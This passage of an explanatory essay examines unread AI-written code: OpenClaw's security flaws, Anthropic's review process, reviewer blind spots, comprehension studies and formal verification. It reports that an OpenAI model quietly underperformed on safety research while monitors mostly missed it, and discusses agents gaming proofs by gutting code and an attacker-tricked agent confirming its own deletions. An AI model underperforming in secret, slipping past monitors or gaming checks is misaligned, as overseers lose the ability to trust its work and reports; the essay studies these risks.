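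Rushed repairs caused new problems. Steinberger admits that the team removed features and accepted regressions for people who ran OpenClaw alone on one machine, mostly to stop attacks that matter when several people share an assistant. The team also moved functions out of the core program into plugins, partly to give attackers fewer ways in. In late April this half-finished move contributed to two bad releases, and Steinberger apologised for them in *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week*, another post on the OpenClaw blog. Gateways slowed down, some installations got stuck trying to repair themselves, and several chat connections worked badly.

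Outside companies did much of the work that volunteers could not. NVIDIA engineers helped review reports and strengthen the code, Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, and OpenAI provided computing power and a tool that finds and fixes security flaws. Steinberger now leads a team at OpenAI, so neither he nor OpenAI is a neutral judge of the results.

OpenAI also backed an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which used AI to search for flaws and had people check the findings. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own post from 21 September, the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. In some cases, the program checked permission for one thing and then acted on another. In others, a person could keep using a running task after the owner had withdrawn their access. The team has fixed all the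 flaws it could act on.

OpenClaw had improved a lot between February and autumn. Posts on the OpenClaw blog describe a non-profit foundation with full-time staff, a slower-moving release for people who value stability, and a Microsoft product built on OpenClaw. But ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 left its sandbox for untrusted code off by default and stored secrets unencrypted. Five days after the audit post, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a new high-severity flaw, a missing permission check in the connection to Slack.

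### Did unread code cause the flaws?

Unread code probably added to the total, but the number of advisories doesn't show by how much. Each advisory records a flaw that somebody found and the maintainers normally fixed, so in the first section's model of accumulation it counts as a flaw leaving the codebase. Suppose two programs each contain 1,000 flaws, and people find and fix 600 in the popular one and 50 in the obscure one. The popular program would have 12 times as many advisories but fewer remaining flaws.

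OpenClaw had so many reported flaws partly because it attracted extraordinary attention. Steinberger calls every CVE against it "a career trophy", and AI tools made it easier to search for flaws. The program's powers also raised the count. A missing check in a shopping-list app might let a stranger see what someone is buying, which nobody would bother to report, but in OpenClaw the same mistake can let the stranger run commands. Each chat platform it connects to is another way in.

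The project also changed very quickly. In the spring talk, Steinberger said it had about 30,000 commits, or roughly one published advisory for every 64 commits. It's hard to say whether that rate is high without a figure for a similar program whose code people wrote and read.

The available comparisons are poor. Latent Space's *The Two Sides of OpenClaw* (2026) reports that OpenClaw received 60 times as many security reports as curl, a decades-old program for transferring data. But curl does a much narrower job, and more than half of OpenClaw's reports were invalid.

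The Trail of Bits audits come closer to a fair test, because the same firm searched human-written projects with similar tools. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in the first week, an average of at least ten per project. A maintainer quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* describes nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in a project that had been audited the year before. OpenClaw's 24 do not look extraordinary next to these figures. However, the projects differ in size, not every bug is a security flaw, and OpenClaw had fixed hundreds of flaws before its audit ended. None of these projects is a human-written assistant with OpenClaw's powers, age and popularity, so a fair comparison doesn't seem to exist.

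The kinds of flaws are better evidence than their number. The same naming mistake on so many platforms suggests that nobody had an overview of how the program checked identities, as one would expect if its main author skipped the parts that looked routine. But the mistake also affected Discord support, which began as an outsider's pull request, the kind of code Steinberger says he does look at. Some weaknesses were also deliberate. Steinberger connected his own assistant to a public Discord server knowing that he had not yet built a sandbox.

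To separate these causes, researchers could trace each flaw to the commit that introduced it and compare the code Steinberger read with the code he didn't. They would need a record of what he read, but he put most of his changes straight into the main codebase without one.

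## How much code people can still review

Steinberger could not have read 6,600 commits in a month, and companies run into the same limit once agents write most of their code. Anthropic gave figures for its own code in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators on 26 October to sell shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly direct and review its work instead of writing code line by line. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026).

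### Can an engineer read 45 times as much?

The reported figures are ratios rather than line counts, so estimating reading time requires assuming a starting volume and a reading speed. If an engineer contributed 50 lines a day in 2024 and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, reading a day's code took ten minutes. At 45 times that volume, the engineer contributes 2,250 lines a day, which take 7.5 hours to read.

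| Assumed lines a day in 2024 | Lines a day at 45 times | Hours at 300 lines an hour | Hours at 500 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 900 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2,250 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4,500 | 15.0 | 9.0 |

Both assumptions are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their being exact. If reading speed hasn't changed, anyone whose code took more than 11 minutes a day to read in 2024 would now need more than eight hours a day.

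The 45-fold figure is a bigger source of doubt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the example, that would be 400 lines, or 80 minutes of reading, which is a manageable burden. Going from 8 to 45 times would mean that output rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. That may have happened, or the two figures may count different things. Montoro points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or explain how much of the code reaches users without human changes.

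The 90% share also depends on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier 90% claim by Anthropic's chief executive and put the share of merged lines nearer 50%, or possibly close to 90% if the count included scripts that people run once and throw away. Anthropic's own figure for merged code had passed 80% by May 2026, so the dispute is now mostly about the past.

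Lines of code are also a crude measure of how much work there is to review. If an agent renames a function in 1,000 places, a person can check the 1,000 changed lines in a minute. Reviewing a one-line change to a login system can take an afternoon, because the reviewer has to read all the unchanged code that depends on it. SlopCodeBench found that agents tend to write wordier code than people do. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much.

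### Letting risk decide what people read

One way to cope is to save human attention for the changes that could do the most damage. The team that builds Claude Code works this way. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes its aim as the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, summarises the process, which includes these steps:

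1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a new session.
2. Several agents search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and only those that survive the vote appear on the pull request.
3. A separate security review blocks the merge until someone has dealt with its findings.
4. The automatic tests must pass again on the project's servers.
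5. A classifier judges how risky the change is and decides how many people must review it, which can be none.

This shift happened quickly. When Anthropic released its AI review tool in March, it stressed that approving a change was "still a human call".

The early results look good. Between June and September, merged pull requests more than doubled and the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the team went from 1,000 pull requests with 5% reverted to 2,000 with 3% reverted, it would have undone 60 changes instead of 50. The models writing the code were probably getting better too, so it's hard to tell how much the review process helped.

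A more basic problem is that reverts only record faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. A fifth copy of an upload check doesn't cause a revert, and neither does a security flaw that no attacker has found yet. If the team keeps cutting human review until reverts or incidents rise, it will find out fairly quickly whether it is missing too many faults that break the product, but it could take years to find out the same about duplicated code and undiscovered security flaws.

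The classifier also has to identify dangerous changes before anyone reviews them. If 50 of a team's 1,000 monthly changes are dangerous and the classifier catches 90% of them, the other five would be merged without human review. These are likely to look harmless, like the gateway setting that let a link take over an OpenClaw user's computer.

Osmani, who co-wrote the Claude Code team's account, used to advise developers to review every line of generated code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) now argues that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that careful human reading is only one way to review it. Owning the decision gives that person a reason to care about the checks, but it doesn't give them knowledge of the code. For someone who answers for 45 changes a day, the decision can easily become the rubber stamp that Microsoft's developers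 described.

### What AI review catches

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives results from several months of using the review tool inside the company.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive review comments | 54%, up from 16% before the tool |
| Pull requests of over 1,000 changed lines | 84% had findings, 7.5 issues on average |
| Pull requests of under 50 changed lines | 31% had findings, 0.5 issues on average |
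| Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |
| Average length and cost of a review | About 20 minutes, $15 to $25 |

In one case, an engineer's one-line change to a running service looked routine but would have stopped the service from checking who its users were. The tool flagged the change as critical, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught the problem alone. In another case, the tool was reviewing a change to TrueNAS, a storage system, when it found an old bug in nearby code that kept erasing stored encryption keys. A person reading only the changed lines would have had little reason to look there.

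AI reviewers can also repeat a review more times than a person would. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

The figure of under 1% is less impressive than it looks because it leaves out any comments that engineers thought were wrong but ignored. It also leaves out the bugs that the tool missed, which matter most if nobody else will read the code.

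Anthropic's test on past incidents at claude.ai, its chat website, is a better guide to what automated review misses. The test found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind those incidents. These bugs had all got past the company's engineers and tests, so they were probably harder to spot than most, and catching a third of them is a real gain. But the other two-thirds would still have reached users. In the first section's model, removing a third of the flaws from each change makes up for a 50% increase in the number of changes, and Anthropic's output has grown by far more than that.

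Comparisons between review tools mostly tell buyers which company ran the comparison. Qodo, which sells a rival tool, reports that its product beat Anthropic's by 12 points on F1 in a benchmark of its own design. F1 combines precision (P), the share of a tool's reports that are real bugs, with recall (R), the share of the real bugs that it reports:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Two tools can have the same combined score but differ in how many bugs they miss and how many false alarms they raise. Suppose a program has 100 bugs. One tool reports 50 problems, all of them real, and another reports 100, of which 67 are real. Both score about 67. A team whose engineers still read all the code might prefer the first tool because it raises no false alarms, but a team that has stopped reading should prefer the second because it leaves 33 bugs in the code instead of 50.

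### Do smaller changes help?

Anthropic's figures give some support to the old advice to split work into smaller pull requests. The tool found an average of 0.5 issues in changes of under 50 lines, or more than 10 per thousand lines. It found an average of 7.5 in changes of over 1,000 lines, or fewer than 7.5 per thousand. It may overlook more when it has more to read, in which case smaller changes would help it find more bugs. Large changes may also just contain more routine code, with less to get wrong.

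Smaller changes don't reduce the total reading, though. An engineer with 2,250 lines to review still needs 7.5 hours if they arrive as 45 pull requests of 50 lines each. If it takes two minutes to work out what each one is for, the review takes another hour and a half. Some flaws also become harder to see. If two pull requests had each added half of OpenClaw's gateway flaw, both could have looked reasonable.

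### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

AI review has the same weakness as StrongDM's testing, because the model that checks the code may miss the same problems as the model that wrote it. Statisticians call such shared mistakes correlated errors. Using separate sessions, as Sumner did for Bun, keeps the reasoning behind the code from influencing the review, but the models in both sessions still have the same training.

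AI review is limited by flaws that look correct to every copy of the model. Suppose a change contains 100 flaws, including 15 of this kind, and each review catches 80% of whatever remains of the other 85.

| Reviews by the same model | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 10 | 15 |

The second review is well worth having, but rounds after the third add almost nothing. A reader with different blind spots who catches two-thirds of the 15 remaining bugs would leave five. Voting is a sensible way to remove false alarms, but it can make the results worse, because if only one session in five recognises a real bug, the other four may vote it down.

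paddo has some evidence that this happens in practice. Every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, so paddo looked through the logs of personal projects for cases where a different model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. There were 51, and in 29 of them the second model found a serious bug.

That is a high rate, but it comes from one developer, who may have asked for a second opinion mostly on difficult changes. The logs also don't show how many of the 29 bugs another Claude session would have found. A fair test would be to give the same changes to a second Claude session and to a different model, then compare the results. Even so, paddo's numbers are a good reason to try a second model, since an extra review is a small burden compared with a serious bug.

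### Amazon's outages and human sign-off

Amazon's experience shows how hard it is to tell whether unread AI code has caused a failure. In early March 2026, its shopping website had four serious incidents in one week. One lasted about six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

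Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also disputed an earlier Financial Times report about its cloud division. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a disruption in December on a person who had set up access controls incorrectly.

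Internal documents complicate Amazon's account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times, which saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, and the second did not. According to CNBC, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop.

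The friction seems to have been a 90-day "code safety reset". NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that it covered 335 critical systems and required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. This may be compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved.

If Amazon is right about the causes, reading the code more carefully would not have prevented the incident that involved AI, because the fault was in the advice. A second person might still have questioned what the engineer was about to do. The reset is therefore better evidence of how a large company responds to unreliable systems than of how AI-written code affects them. Like the Claude Code team's approach, it reserves human review for the places where a mistake would do the most harm.

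### Code that trains and monitors AI models

When Claude Code or a shopping site breaks, users complain, but some of Anthropic's other code has no such users. Montoro notes that, according to the filing, Claude also helps produce training data and works on automated evaluations and safety audits. A mistake in this work may change or hide a future model's behavior without causing a visible failure.

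Suppose an agent writes this loop to test whether a new model will help with dangerous requests:

```python
for case in safety_cases:
    try:
        results.append(run_test(model, case))
    except Exception:
        continue
```

Suppose a program that tests a model's safety skips any test that crashes. This is broad exception handling, the most common code smell in the study by Liu and colleagues. If the model's worst answers are so long that they crash the test, the results leave them out and the model looks safer than it is. Nobody reports a problem, and the company may release the model or use it to write the next round of tests.

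A model may also do poor work on such code for reasons other than a lack of skill. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. The calculation about blind spots assumed a reviewer doing its best. A tendency to do less than its best on certain subjects could affect every copy of a model, so adding more copies as reviewers would not help.

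In the amended filing quoted by Europa Press, Anthropic says it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It also warns that its data on the pace of development arrive late, so the company might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

People could probably still read the most sensitive code if a company made it a priority. If a tenth of the 2,250 lines in the earlier example affected how models are trained or monitored, reading that tenth would take 45 minutes a day. But it is hard to identify those lines, because safety tests run on the same servers and use the same shared libraries as everything else. A change that a classifier labels as routine maintenance could still alter the test results.

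## Whether people understand code they did not write

Reading the most sensitive code only helps if people understand it. Programmers used to get much of that understanding from writing the code themselves. Experiments suggest that people who let AI write code often understand it less well immediately afterwards, but none seems to have tested professionals who maintain a large system that agents wrote.

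### A quiz after 35 minutes of coding

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how well programmers learned an unfamiliar tool with and without AI. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, but their main finding goes against the company's commercial interest.

The participants were 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and fetching records while handling any that were missing. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

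The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. (Anthropic's summary gives 67%, but the paper's difference of 4.15 points out of 27 comes to 15 percentage points.) The paper's statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points for the gap, so AI access probably reduced learning, but by an uncertain amount. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

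The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more mistakes to fix, with a median of three errors compared with one for people who used AI. A typical Trio mistake is to write `trio.sleep(1)` instead of `await trio.sleep(1)`, so the program doesn't pause. Someone who has spent five minutes finding that out will probably recognise the mistake in the quiz.

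Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
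| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. This suggests people can use AI without learning less, but these groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores.

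### From one library to a large system

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned participants to the two groups, so their result is good evidence that access to AI can reduce what programmers learn from a short task. It is much weaker evidence about the maintainers of a large system. The participants were learning a general tool, whereas a maintainer has to know why a particular program works the way it does. Maintainers also return to the same code for years, so they could catch up on what they missed, or the gaps in their understanding could add up. They can also normally use AI when something breaks, while the participants couldn't use it on the quiz.

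The assistant was also a chatbot, and people had to decide what to ask it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less of the user. This is plausible, but their study did not test it.

Other studies of learning have found mixed results. In Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, 275 students worked with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave only hints, or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the programming task than the group without AI, but the three groups' conceptual understanding did not differ significantly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) analyzes the records of 10,419 people on the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those linked to two elite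 competitions. This correlation does not show that AI use slowed improvement, because people who are losing interest might both lean on AI and stop improving.

### Testing people on their own agent's code

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the question of maintenance by asking people about code they had just submitted as their own. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe, without knowing they would be questioned afterward. Half used an agent that edited the files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

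| Question about the participant's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

On the second question, agent users did little better at recognising their own code than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. But recognising code matters little to someone who can open the file. The last two questions are closer to what a maintainer does. Agent users were much worse at explaining what a part of the code was for, but about as good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

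The students then had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, without the agent. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers' statistical model estimated that the agent's better starting code raised performance on this task by about 18 percentage points, while its users' weaker understanding lowered it by about 20. These estimates are uncertain because the researchers could assign tools at random but not understanding. If they are right, better code can partly make up for weaker understanding, at least for a small change. That would help explain why Borg and colleagues found no clear penalty when new developers took over AI-assisted code.

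People who reviewed the agent's edits understood the code better than those who did not. The seven who approved changes file by file scored 78% on average, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending the next request. Chatbot users did better than both groups, averaging about 84%. The seven reviewers also knew more about web programming to begin with.

### A security fix that sounded right

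An auditor has to find faults, which is harder than describing code that works. The nearest evidence comes from a class taught by Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. According to LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), he asked students to fix a security vulnerability in an AI agent. Their coding assistant proposed a "two-phase confirmation protocol", which sounded robust but was completely broken. About 80% of students lost points because, Kästner says, "they just believed what the agent did".

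LeadDev doesn't explain the flaw, but such a design could fail by letting the agent confirm its own requests. Suppose an agent must request permission to delete a file, receive a code, and send the code back to confirm. If the program gives the code to the agent instead of the user, an agent tricked by an attacker can complete both steps itself. Both phases would still run as described, and a test that sends the right code would pass, so a reader would have to ask who is supposed to confirm the request to find the problem.

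The class had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many students would have written a broken fix by themselves. General suspicion of AI doesn't seem to be enough protection. *Supporting Students in Navigating LLM-Generated Insecure Code* (2025) reports that over 95% of students, including those with a critical attitude to AI, remained vulnerable to insecure code when they worked with a model that researchers had set up to write it. Professionals would presumably do better.

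### Naur's theory and Storey's cognitive debt

The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey, like some others, calls comprehension debt "cognitive debt". In a February post, Storey (2026) writes that this debt is in developers' minds, whereas technical debt is in the code. Her example is the student team from the first section that could no longer make simple changes safely. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Storey doesn't say how much of the code AI had written, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show that AI caused it.

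Storey takes the idea from Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, who argued that a programmer's main product is a theory of how the program deals with some part of the world. By "theory" Naur meant working knowledge of a kind that lets someone do three things:

1. Explain which real activity each part of the program serves.
2. Justify why each part is the way it is.
3. See how best to fit in a new demand, by recognising what it has in common with things the program already does.

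His main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend for a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and advice from the first group. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length and added patches that would have ruined the design. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

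Researchers now see something closely resembling this in agents, which often add a new function when a suitable one already exists. An agent starting a new session is in much the same position as the second group, since it has the text of the program but nobody to correct it. Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program may keep producing useful results for years, and people notice its death only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently.

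Naur's evidence is a few cases from his own experience and that of people he knew. His claim that no documentation could fully convey a program's theory is hard to test. The blogger codepoetics replies in *Holding A Theory* that a program's text does carry part of its theory, and that language models are unusually good at following that part, though they also tend to extend programs in odd ways.

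### Losing the practice needed to take over

A team might accept some cognitive debt if its engineers could step in when the agents failed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this plan is unreliable. In industrial plants, designers automated whatever they could and left operators with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" (quoted in Inner Airmanship, 2018), including watching the machinery and handling emergencies. Operators then get less practice, so their skills deteriorate, while the work left to them is the hardest part. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that switching from watching a process to controlling it takes time.

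In software, agents take over the routine bugs and leave people with the failures that agents can't fix. Engineers learn where a system's data comes from and which error messages are misleading by tracing ordinary faults through it. If they have only approved repairs, they must learn this during an outage. The debugging result from Shen and Tamkin suggests a further problem, because their participants never acquired the skill. Experienced engineers may lose their debugging skill slowly, so a company might not notice a shortage until the people who learned without agents have left.

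How much this matters depends on how often agents fail. If they can soon repair nearly every fault, the lost practice will do little harm in most products. It would still matter to an auditor, whose job includes checking whether agents describe their repairs accurately.

### The case for not worrying

People who are relaxed about unread code point out that nobody ever understood all of a large system. Justin Megawarne, a consultant quoted by LeadDev, says most people didn't understand their codebases even before AI. An engineer at a big company may know two or three parts well and use the rest without knowing how it works. Many businesses also depend on old programs whose authors have retired. By Naur's definition, these programs were dead long before agents arrived, but their owners found ways to keep using them.

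In a human-written system, somebody understood each part at some point. Storey notes that the theory of a large program is usually spread across many people, and a puzzled engineer can often find the right person to ask. When nobody has read an agent's change, there may be no one to ask. Human-written code loses this advantage as its authors leave or forget, so the advantage is greatest for recent code.

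Maintainers can also ask a model to explain code on demand, and they can get answers faster and ask more follow-up questions than with most colleagues. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) herself suggests that AI could help teams keep their shared understanding visible. If a maintainer needs to understand one function in the middle of the night, a good explanation then may be more useful than having read the function a year earlier.

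It is less clear whether explanations help people understand the code. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the two people who had AI write the code and then asked about it got the best scores. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, the six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, the lowest of the groups using four ways of prompting, perhaps because the most confused people were the ones asking. Some explanations are also easier to check than others. An engineer can check whether a function rejects negative numbers by trying one. But unless the team has kept an earlier agent's plan or conversation, a model's explanation that the agent chose a design for speed may be a plausible invention.

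Taking on cognitive debt can also be a sensible choice. Haldar's *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* compares it to technical debt that a team takes on deliberately to gain speed. This argument is good for a prototype that the team will throw away in a month, but weaker for software that other people will depend on, because those people carry much of the risk.

### Is an agent like a compiler?

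Programmers long ago stopped reading the machine instructions that compilers produce. On this view, coding agents are the next step, and reading source code will soon seem just as odd.

People had good reasons to trust compilers. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes how other checks replaced reading every instruction when that became impractical. Researchers proved compilers correct, wrote standard test suites, checked individual translations against the source code, and compared how several compilers handled the same random programs. The precedent therefore supports giving up human reading only when strong evidence of another kind replaces it.

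Those checks work because a programming language has defined rules. Take this line:

```python
if goods > 100: goods = goods * 0.9
```

Two compilers may turn the code into different instructions, but the result should be the same for any given value of `goods`. If the program gives a discount on 95 when built with one compiler but not with the other, at least one compiler is wrong. Compilers have bugs, and some languages leave certain cases undefined, but for most programs there is a right answer to compare with.

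A manager might ask an agent to "give customers 10% off orders over $100". If a customer buys $95 of goods and pays $8 in tax, the total is $103. One agent might apply the discount because the total is over $100, while another might not because the goods cost only $95. Both would have followed the request, and reading the code alone can't show which result the manager wanted. The request also doesn't specify whether delivery counts toward the $100, whether the discount combines with a voucher, or what happens if the customer returns half of the order.

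The manager could write a more precise request, but as Osmani observes, a specification that describes a program completely is more or less the program itself, in a form that a computer can't run. Many of the questions also come up only once customers start using the software.

Agent-written code also differs from compiler output in how it is maintained. Programmers who use a compiler keep the source code and make changes by editing it and compiling again, so nobody has to maintain the machine instructions. Teams that use agents normally keep the generated code and build on it, but leave the requests that produced it in old conversations, so the code is the only complete record of what the program does.

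The comparison works best when something outside the agent already determines the correct result, as the old Zig version did when agents translated Bun. That also helps explain why Sumner could argue that Bun's maintainers still understood it. When building a new feature, an agent is more like a contractor, who may do excellent work but has to guess what the client meant.

### What an auditor needs to understand

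An auditor could try to understand every line, the overall design, or whichever part turns out to matter. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and 53% said they focused on the approach behind a change. Even unlimited reading time would not be enough, because every line of OpenClaw's username check could look correct to a reader who didn't know that a Telegram username can pass to someone else.

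Knowing a program's design is more useful to an auditor than reading functions at random, because the auditor then knows where to look. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them gives access to unauthorized users. An auditor who reads 60 functions chosen at random has a 0.6% chance of reading that one. An auditor who knows that all outside requests should pass through a single permission check can read that check closely, then search for requests that bypass it.

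But a design only describes what should be true. An agent may have added a second route that bypasses the permission check, and the diagram won't show it. The auditor therefore also needs to be able to pick any part of the program and find out what it actually does. This is the most important of the three kinds of understanding for an audit, and the design makes it practical. Reading every line makes sense only for small parts where a mistake would be disastrous.

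Naur's three abilities would make a practical test of whether a team can support such an audit. The auditor could choose a part of the program, such as the discount rule, and ask what business rule it serves, why it compares the amounts it does, and what would have to change if the threshold depended on the country. The team could use a model to find the answers, as long as a person then predicted what would happen to the $103 order and ran the program to check. If the team passed this test for all of 60 randomly chosen parts, the share of the program's parts it couldn't explain would probably be below 5%.

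Many teams would struggle to establish the reasons behind agent-written code, because only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Keeping agents' plans and conversations with the code would be an easy improvement. Keeping people able to investigate will take more effort, since Bainbridge's argument applies to auditors as well. Engineers would need to trace some faults themselves, including ones an agent could fix faster.

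## Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

An auditor working by hand can examine only a small part of a program. Formal verification can cover every possible input by proving mathematically that the program has a stated property. It used to take experts years, so it was impractical for most projects. Anthropic, working with Theorem, a start-up that builds verification tools, announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project shows that proofs have become much easier to produce, but each one covers less than "verified library" suggests.

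### A specification, a proof and a checker

Suppose a function returns item number `i` from a list, counting from 0:

```text
get(list, i):
    if i < length(list): return list[i]
    otherwise: return nothing
```

In a language such as C, a program that reads outside a list may return whatever the computer has stored next to it, such as someone's password. To rule this out, a programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For `get`, the specification could be that, for every list and every whole number `i`, it never reads a position below 0 or above length − 1.

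A test might try 0, 2 and 100 on a list of three items, and the function would pass, but a proof has to cover every `i`. The function checks that `i` is less than the length before it reads the list, so `i` can't be too high. But nothing guarantees that `i` is at least 0, so the proof fails. This exposes a bug, because −1 passes the check and makes the function read memory before the start of the list. Once the programmer changes the condition to `0 <= i and i < length(list)`, the proof succeeds.

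People or models write such proofs in a formal language, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called a proof checker verifies each step. Rocq and Lean are two widely used systems for writing and checking proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that the task suits language models because the checker, a small program, rejects any invalid proof and the model must try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code.

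An auditor can then read the specification and trust the checker, whoever wrote the code and the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved properties of libsignal, the main implementation of the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read older messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but they depend on only about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules describing the processor. At 300 lines an hour, one of the speeds assumed in the section on review, reading those 26,000 lines would take about 87 hours, while reading the proofs would take more than ten working years. Specifications are denser than ordinary code, so 87 hours is probably too low.

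### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing a specification for each library by reusing tests that already existed. The libraries all take part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software with random inputs. Each project supplies a fuzz harness, a short program that passes the input to some of the library's functions. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the method, called OSS-Verify, turns a harness into a proof:

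1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that stop the program when it misuses memory, so that a silent error becomes a crash.
2. Software combines this program with formal descriptions of RISC-V and Linux to generate the specification, which is roughly that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.
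4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new specification for the patched program, and Claude proves that instead.

An agent could cheat at the last step by removing most of what the library does, since a program that does nothing can't crash. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for an audit.

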